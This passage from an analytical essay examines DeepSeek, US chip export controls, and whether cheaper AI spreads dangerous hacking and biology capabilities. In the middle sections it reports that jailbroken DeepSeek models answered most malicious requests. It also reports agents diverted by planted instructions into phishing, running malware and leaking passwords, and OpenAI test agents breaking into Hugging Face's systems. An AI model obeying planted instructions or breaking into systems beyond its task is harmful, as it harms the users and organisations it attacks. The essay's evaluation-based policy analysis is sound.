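On this view, the controls may speed up Chinese AI. Brookings adds that Chinese companies could already buy restricted chips on a black market or use chips located in other countries. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, likewise describes R1 as arriving "contrary to what export controls promised". The Hinrich Foundation (2025), which works on trade, reached a similar conclusion about denying China technology. Jensen Huang argued that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese chip makers will take their customers.

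The second step is true but weak evidence, since the H800 was legal until the flaw in the rules was fixed. The third is partly right. DualPipe and the limit of four machines per token were direct responses to slow connections. But DeepSeek's largest saving came from the mixture of experts, which needs more communication between chips than an ordinary design, so slow connections were a reason to avoid that design. A general shortage of chips may still have pushed DeepSeek towards a design with fewer operations.

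RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Heim, gives three answers to the scarcity argument. First, American companies also work constantly on efficiency. Second, scarcity limits experiments and therefore how many good methods a company discovers; if it were an advantage, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. Third, the controls had not had time to work. The point about start-ups is hasty, because a moderate shortage could make a rich and talented team more efficient without helping a poor one. The point about experiments is stronger, because developers use so much of their computing power for them.

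### The argument that the controls matter more

Amodei, Lin and Heim start from the dates. DeepSeek had access to 10,000 A100s from before the first rules, and its H800s probably shipped before October 2023. Lin and Heim believe that V3 would have been harder to train if officials had banned the H800 promptly and left DeepSeek with the H20. A rough calculation supports them, up to a point. If training time rises in proportion to the loss of speed, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken

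54 × 6.7 ≈ 360 days

on 2,048 H20s, or 54 days on about 13,700 of them. For a company with 50,000 chips, as Patel and colleagues estimate, that would have been a serious burden but not an impossible one.

They also argue that efficiency makes a lead in chips more valuable, because those with more chips can use the same methods to get better performance. Controls can't do much about the access effect, but they can limit how much Chinese companies benefit from this performance effect.

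A cheap training run also doesn't reduce the need for chips in most of their uses, above all running reasoning models for customers. This is why Lin and Heim wanted a ban on the H20 chip, which is poor at training but good at running finished models.

Amodei also doubted that the controls were meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

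Some of his evidence can also be used against the controls. He writes that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. This counters the scarcity argument, but it also implies that the controls had achieved little against DeepSeek by January 2025. He treats DeepSeek's reported mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as a sign that the controls worked, since without them it would have owned only the best chips. Someone who thinks the controls leak can point to the H100s, which must have been smuggled if the reports are right. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

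### What would prove each side wrong

Amodei came closest to naming a test. His case for the controls fails if Chinese companies get millions of advanced chips by 2027 despite serious enforcement, or if they match the most capable American models without those chips. Heim thinks the real test will come when Chinese companies have to expand or replace data centres built before the restrictions. If the next models need 100,000 chips each, he expects the controls to hurt Chinese developers significantly. If Chinese companies kept pace through a full round of new data centres, using chips from outside American control, that would be strong evidence against him.

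The opposing side was less explicit, but its argument can also be tested. If scarcity makes Chinese developers better, they should gain on American companies as the controls tighten. It would count against this if Chinese models fell further behind, or if Chinese developers delayed or shrank their models for lack of chips. People who claim only that the controls are too leaky to matter should change their minds if Chinese companies can get far less computing power than they want to buy.

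Defenders of the controls, however, can blame any Chinese success on poor enforcement, and opponents can attribute any Chinese weakness to something other than chips. The tests are therefore useful only if one also checks what rules were in force and how well officials enforced them.

### DeepSeek on its own shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the controls were a problem for his company. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* quotes him: "Our problem has never been funding; it’s the embargo on high-end chips." He has a reason to complain, because he would benefit if Washington lifted the embargo, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that scarcity was good for DeepSeek.

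The company's 2026 paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives some indirect evidence. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4's pre-training used three times as much compute as V3's, roughly a year and a half later. If compute had grown fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported for frontier training, V4 would have used about eight times as much. A shortage of chips would explain the difference, though DeepSeek may also have preferred a cheaper run. DeepSeek estimates that V4's reasoning trails the best models by about three to six months, so the slower growth had not left it far behind.

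V4's engineering also makes limits on the connections between chips less useful. DeepSeek divides the model's experts into small groups, and while the chips compute with one group, they exchange data for the next. Because the computation takes longer than the communication, slower connections need not slow the model down. DeepSeek tested this on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and measured speeds 1.5 to 1.7 times those of good older methods in ordinary use. This shows that DeepSeek can run such models efficiently on Chinese hardware, which is easier than training them on it.

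Yang claims in *Dynamic Precision Export Control* that American export controls and a shortage of chips slowed DeepSeek's planned R2 model in 2025, and that Beijing's pressure to use Huawei's chips added to the delay. If so, both the controls and Beijing's response to them held DeepSeek back. Yang is an outsider arguing for a particular policy, so this claim is weaker evidence than Liang's remark.

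### The H20 and H200 reversals

After DeepSeek, the United States first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped its sales, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The formal rule followed in January 2026 and replaced a presumption of refusal with a decision on each application, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. Some approvals looked careless. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*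 describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed office was empty and whose owners had ties to a restricted investment firm.

Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. In July a senior American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company's American allowance was probably up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

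On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. Huang had left the company the week before. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's sales. Nvidia may not have counted undelivered chips as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

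The H200 episode is a poor test of export controls, since the Chinese government blocked the chips for most of 2026 after Washington had agreed to their sale. But it does show how easily Amodei's condition could fail. Washington had approved at least ten Chinese buyers, and if each was allowed 100,000 chips, together they could have bought a million, the quantity he thought would be hard to smuggle. The episode also weakens Huang's argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because Beijing wanted to avoid that dependence.

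### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. 80,000 Hours considers these rentals the companies' largest source of American computing power. Tencent rents chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

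This was not obviously illegal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing as a service, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. After R1, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* pointed out that a bill to change this had passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

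The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS (2026), finally issued a rule in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. On 750 such chips, a company would need

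- about 8 days for R1's additional training (147,000 chip-hours);
- about five months for all of V3's training (2,788,000 chip-hours);
- about 15 months for a run three times as large, like V4's.

The rule therefore restricts new frontier models much more than the cheap training that made DeepSeek famous. Its effect can't be measured yet, since data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may also face legal challenges, because BIS had previously supported new legislation that would give the agency this power.

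Smuggling seems to be a smaller source of chips. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 at $30,000 each. Enforcement can help. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, though some of those buyers may have started renting chips in Malaysia instead. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming cards in 2026 to use for AI, because the cards fall just below the export limits.

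### Chinese-made chips

Export controls would matter less if China could make enough good chips. In February 2025 Lin and Heim considered Huawei uncompetitive. Its Ascend 910B chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while leading companies tripled performance with each generation. They also noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of chip components for Huawei in breach of the controls.

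Memory is another bottleneck. In December 2024, the United States banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, but press reports had revealed the plan in July, which gave Chinese companies five months to stockpile it. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

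By August 2026, James nevertheless described Chinese chips as having cornered the home market. Opponents of the controls can cite this as the result they warned about. But Beijing's import limits removed much of the foreign competition, and China can still have too few chips even if domestic firms supply most of them.

### The compute ratio

For late 2026, 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. It estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. These figures fit together fairly well. If China lost two-thirds of its computing, a ratio of 16 would become

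16 × 3 = 48

The three figures agree only approximately because one covers chips in use, another covers production, and the third is a forecast. Outsiders also can't count chips directly, and the ratio depends on whether a chip that ByteDance rents in Norway counts as Chinese.

In January 2025 Amodei had guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the controls to widen that gap greatly. The later ratio is consistent with his prediction, although it compares countries, not companies. The controls don't explain the whole gap, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do and would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. But Liang's remark and the use of gaming cards for AI both suggest that DeepSeek would have bought more if it could.

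The evidence so far supports defenders of the controls more strongly on chips than on models. China has far less computing power than the United States, and much of what it has depends on American suppliers, but its best models were only months behind in 2026. Distillation probably makes up for part of the shortfall in computing power. If the November rule holds and the lag stays the same through 2027, it will be much harder to argue that access to chips determines who can build frontier models.

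### Who supports the controls

Amodei competes with DeepSeek and Huang sells chips, so both had money at stake. That is a good reason to give more weight to chip counts and measured lags than to either man's forecasts, though it doesn't make either argument wrong.

The controls also divide both camps in the dispute over scale. Ethics critics who worry about concentrated power can object that the controls shield a few rich American companies from a competitor that gives its models away. Others may accept them as a limit on an authoritarian government's use of AI. Some safety researchers fear that the controls will intensify a race in which the United States and China both neglect safety. Brundage wants both strict controls and cooperation between the two governments. Amodei wants the controls to keep the United States and its allies ahead, perhaps permanently. 80,000 Hours argues that the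 United States has room to slow down because China depends on American chips.

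## Whether efficiency spreads dangerous capability

Chip controls and compute thresholds can keep dangerous AI in a few hands only as long as it is expensive to build. DeepSeek's releases made many safety researchers doubt that it would stay expensive. They reasoned that if the cost of an ability keeps falling, criminals, terrorists and small states will one day have what only the richest companies have now. By late 2026 there was much more evidence on this than in January 2025, but most of it concerned hacking and little concerned biology.

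### The access effect and the performance effect

The reasoning is older than DeepSeek. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who gains when training becomes more efficient. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations at a rate that depends on chip prices, and operations buy performance at a rate that depends on methods:

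performance = f_methods(f_chips(investment))

As both rates improve over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as prediction error. A capability is a kind of problem the model can solve in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

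Suppose efficiency rises fourfold a year, and a dangerous capability X needs a model that would cost $250 million to train with year-0 methods. Three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $20 million and $4 million. The table shows the value of each budget in year-0 dollars and which developers can build a model with X.

| Year | Cost of X | $100 million budget | $20 million budget | $4 million budget |
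|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 million | $100 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 1 | $62.5 million | $400 million (has X) | $80 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $15.6 million | $1,600 million (has X) | $320 million (has X) | $64 million |
| 3 | $3.9 million | $6,400 million (has X) | $1,280 million (has X) | $256 million (has X) |

The richest developer gets X first and the poorest gets it two years later. By then the richest can train a model worth 25 times as much. If a more dangerous capability, Y, needs $4 billion in year-0 dollars, the richest developer reaches it in year 3, just as the poorest reaches X. Without rounding to whole years, the delay between two developers is

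delay in years = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If one developer has 25 times the budget of another, the smaller one reaches the same capability 2.3 years later when efficiency improves fourfold a year, and 1.4 years later when it improves tenfold a year. Faster efficiency gains shorten the delay, but the richest developer still reaches the capability first.

Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Leaders' advantage widens because their budgets grow and they keep some of their methods secret. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. But followers catch up on tasks where better performance eventually stops being useful.

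The most important assumption for DeepSeek is that each developer can use only the models it trains itself. If the developer with $20 million publishes its weights in year 2, the one with $4 million gets X a year early, and people with no training budget get it too. Like the $20 million developer, DeepSeek was in the middle, with far more money than a university team but less than OpenAI, and it published its weights.

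### The argument that danger will spread

The day after DeepSeek published its paper on R1, the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland said it pointed to a future of "proliferation by default". He thought many plans for governing AI relied on the need for computing power to limit advanced AI to a few developers. He took the small models trained on R1's outputs as a sign that advanced abilities would run on ordinary hardware, which would make control through hardware much less workable. He granted that training still took industrial amounts of computing.

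Yoshua Bengio made a similar point later that spring in an interview from the VinFuture Prize, *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*. He welcomed cheaper AI because it made the technology more accessible. But he feared that terrorists could use fully open models for disinformation, cyberattacks or even biological weapons, and that competition between the great powers would push safety aside.

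Neither man set the argument out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. Any given AI capability gets cheaper to obtain.
2. Some of these capabilities are dangerous.
3. People who would misuse them don't have access to them now.
4. Defences don't improve as fast as access spreads.

If all four hold, rising efficiency leads to more serious harm unless someone intervenes. In early 2025, only the falling cost was well documented.

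### What a capable model costs to run

For someone who wants to misuse a published model, the cost of running it matters more than the cost of training it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured running costs in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, so a fairer comparison uses tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved. Those tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, about 45 times less.

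Open models aren't always cheaper. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. The next year, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Hoogland's expectation about ordinary hardware has held up less well. Some people ran R1 on their own machines soon after its release, as the non-profit Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter, but the best open models have since grown. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving the model uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top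 on a general index, a much larger gap than that between the best open and closed models.

At $2 an hour per chip, a low price for the newest chips, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour. An organized criminal group could afford that, but a hobbyist probably couldn't for long. Hobbyists can instead pay a hosting company by the token, which lets the company watch for abuse if it wants to. So the price of a given capability has fallen a lot for people with some money and technical skill, but less for people who want to run the best models privately at home.

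### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's low-cost models can spread dangerous capabilities only if they have them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update of R1 and the later V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

However, DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests much more often. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's training to refuse, the updated R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These percentages measure only how often the models complied, and a model that lacks dangerous capabilities can't do much harm by complying. They also matter less for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals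 away.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This vulnerability threatens people who use DeepSeek's models, and is closer to the present harms that concern ethics critics than to the severe risks in the argument about the spread of dangerous capability.

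The announcement had an obvious political purpose. It quoted the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That purpose is a reason to compare the announcement's measurements with other people's, though not to reject them.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were not public, so DeepSeek could not have tuned the model for those. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the challenges, so it is less certain than the other two figures.

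### How far open models trail in hacking

UK AISI used two kinds of test in its July study. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. The other was a set of simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one of these networks, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

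The table sets the results beside three other estimates of the lag in hacking.

| Source and date | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, separate tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
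| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI summarized its results as a lag of four to seven months. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. The testers consider the networks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because they used only a few networks. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter.

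Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, found that the length of the hacking tasks that models complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Open models lag closed models by the same amount of time, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. UK AISI warned that its lag estimate could not predict when open models would match those gains. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early indication. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack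 in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

On another test K3 was further from the frontier than its average suggests. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% by earning partial credit for intermediate stages, but it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Pilz and colleagues describe this kind of threshold, where a moderate difference in performance separates models that have a capability from models that lack it.

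By autumn, open models had moved closer to the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

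The evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference in November. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the test, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in two simulated company networks, and an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met 81%. Most of the difference came from the harder network, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI.

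These results support the claim that efficiency spreads dangerous capability, but open models lag further behind in hacking than the four months that Epoch AI gives for general capability. By December, the leading open model's general lag was only 93 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Developers who tune their models for popular benchmarks may have neglected hacking. If so, the difference between the two lags could disappear quickly once they work on it.

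All the simulated networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones. "The Last Ones" has no defenders who respond to an attack, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path through the network. A great many real companies have small, weakly defended systems, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack such systems if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

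### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old, and restricted access for that reason. The security company AISLE soon disputed that finding such flaws required a model that capable. It gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap open models and reported that they recognized much of what Mythos had found. All eight models it tried spotted one of the best-known flaws, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

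If AISLE was right, restricting Mythos achieved little, because the dangerous capability had already spread. Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models by showing them where to look. A large program may contain 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), of which perhaps five have a serious flaw. Suppose a small model flags 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then raises

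0.9 × 5 + 0.05 × 9,995 ≈ 504 alarms

of which four or five are real. Someone has to check all the rest, and a model that can do this checking reliably is much more useful than one that recognizes a flaw when shown it. An attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working attack, which K3 could not fully do in July.

AISLE sells a system that combines models with other software, so it had a commercial interest in arguing that the system matters more than the model. Its claim has some merit, though, because such a system can narrow the search and discard false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November experiment by another vendor, A Security, that shows how much a good system helps. A Security ran seven models in the same set of four cooperating agents and gave each model the same 100 leads to follow in specially built web applications.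 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed 93% of the planted flaws per run, more than any of the models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85.

A Security's models also received leads, so its test doesn't show whether cheap models can search a large program alone. The costs exclude the work of finding those leads, and the test did not include Mythos or any other Anthropic model. Together, this test and AISLE's experiment suggest that cheap open models are already good at the narrower parts of the job. Frontier models are better mostly at searching without guidance and at long, complicated attacks. A skilled attacker can supply some of that guidance, so open models will probably help skilled attackers sooner than beginners.

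### The evidence on biology

Biological weapons are the most severe scenario that Bengio mentioned, and there is much less evidence for it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out rare information relevant to biological weapons, and that it had refused nothing. He said he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, but that later ones might be. Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders can't judge how rare or useful the information was.

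*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested whether language models help people do laboratory work, which is different from knowing facts about biology. The trial divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to language models and the internet and the other with access only to the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5% of the group with language models and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference of one person.

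The trial is the best evidence so far against the idea that AI had made biological weapons accessible to beginners. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected an effect only if the models had roughly tripled the completion rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (a considerable benefit).

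The trial used models from mid-2025. If open models trail by less than a year, they had reached that level by mid-2026. The result is therefore reassuring about the open models of early 2026 but provides little evidence about later ones. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

Biology may also be an exception to the pattern that the biggest spenders encounter a danger first. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. If a specialized model trained with so little compute turned out to be dangerous, it might fall below a compute threshold, and rich companies might not discover the danger early enough to warn others.

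Ethics critics have long objected that severe scenarios are speculative and distract from current harms. When safety advocates published a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training large models, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the advocates focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the people whom existing systems exploit. The trial gives this objection some support on biology. The objection was also fair for hacking in January 2025, but it is much weaker now because testers have watched open models complete whole simulated attacks.

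The safety side replies that nobody can recall published weights, so by the time there is proof of harm, it is too late to prevent it. This is a good reason to test models before release, but it only weakly supports forbidding a release when the tests find nothing, since one could say the same about any new technology whose effects are uncertain.

### Who lacks access now

Open models add to the danger only insofar as they help people do harm they could not have done otherwise. Government hackers have their own tools and experts, so a free model changes little for them. They can also misuse closed models, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Claude Code in 2025. Criminal groups and others with some skill but little money gain the most from a published model.

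The developer of a closed model can try to stop such people by watching how customers use the model, banning accounts, improving the safeguards after an incident or withdrawing the model. UK AISI notes that these options disappear once the weights are public. The remaining safeguards did little in practice. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, which hardly slowed the testers, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

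Developers of open models can also restrict access at first. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but initially gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The article describes the model as equally useful to companies looking for their own weaknesses and to criminals looking to exploit them.

There is little public evidence on how much harm open models have done. The tests measure what a model can do when an expert uses it, not how many crimes it has been used to commit. In a joint report that November, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, but much of this use was hard to track. If investigators can't easily find ordinary companies that use these models, they are even less likely to notice criminals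 who do. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that open models are harmless, but it also means nobody can show how much worse they have made things.

### Whether defences keep up

The performance effect may give defenders an advantage. If the richest developers always have stronger models than attackers do, they can find weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but warned that it wouldn't work everywhere. In biology, a lead of a year or two may offer little protection, because a better model may not be able to find a cure for something that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

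In software, Anthropic tried the idea with Project Glasswing, which gave a small number of large companies access to Mythos Preview to let them repair their products. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarizes a study of 13 of these companies. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access, each of the 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain shrank to about 40%. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the companies Anthropic chose were large and already good at security. The study counts only disclosed flaws, so it can't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

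Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the repair, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used repairs that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster is therefore not enough if repairs are still slow to be released and installed.

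Supporters of open models reply that openness also helps people defend against attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

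Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, and Delangue about companies like his own. A technology company with good engineers can use a cheap open model to defend itself the day it comes out. Hospitals, local governments and small firms often run old software and have few security staff, so the same model helps their attackers more than it helps them. The balance between attack and defence may therefore depend more on who is attacked than on whether the model is open or closed.

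### Outside scrutiny and the interests of incumbents

Ethics critics also value open models because outsiders can examine them, whereas scrutiny of closed models depends on what their developers allow. The government tests show this benefit is real. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips without having to ask DeepSeek for access, and UK AISI says that some of its safety research needs the weights.

Safety researchers answer that a company can let selected researchers study a model without publishing it. Pilz and colleagues mention such arrangements as a way to get much of the scrutiny with less risk of misuse. But the company usually chooses its own examiners, or at least sets the terms. A law that gave independent researchers a right of access would address this problem better than a voluntary programme.

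Critics also reply that talk of danger protects the companies already in the lead. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic, which sells closed models, warns about open ones. House investigators warned that the risks of Chinese models were increasing, and their first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Lutnick used CAISI's results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

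These interests explain why some people repeat the warnings, but they don't account for the measurements. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, found much the same lag as Epoch AI. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back even though it would have gained from publishing it at once. But the Hugging Face break-in shows that incumbents can also be a source of danger, because the agents responsible belonged to OpenAI.

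The critics' worry about concentrated power still applies even if the danger is real. When Anthropic gives its best security model to a few large American companies, it makes them safer but not their smaller competitors. OpenAI says it is gradually giving more customers access to its own restricted model, which would help. But as long as these programmes are voluntary, the two companies decide who counts as a defender.

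## How much time open weights leave for preparation

Open models usually reach a dangerous capability only after a frontier model has. The preparation interval is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. For hacking, this interval was four to seven months in mid-2026, according to UK AISI's tests.

Neither end of the interval is a precise date. Developers have a capability before they announce it, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public saw it. At the other end, anyone could download Kimi K3 for free, but few people have 64 AI chips to run it on. Defenders can also start early if someone forecasts the capability, so the time they get is

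time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + preparation interval

Suppose a group of hospitals needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable software. If the interval is six months and the hospitals get no warning, they are exposed for six months. Three months' warning would cut the exposure to three months, and they would not be exposed at all if the developer also delayed the open release by three months.

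### The argument for using the interval

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading. Toner accepts most of the case for it. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people will try, and that one success could be catastrophic. She rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. Her argument runs as follows:

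1. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly (the access effect).
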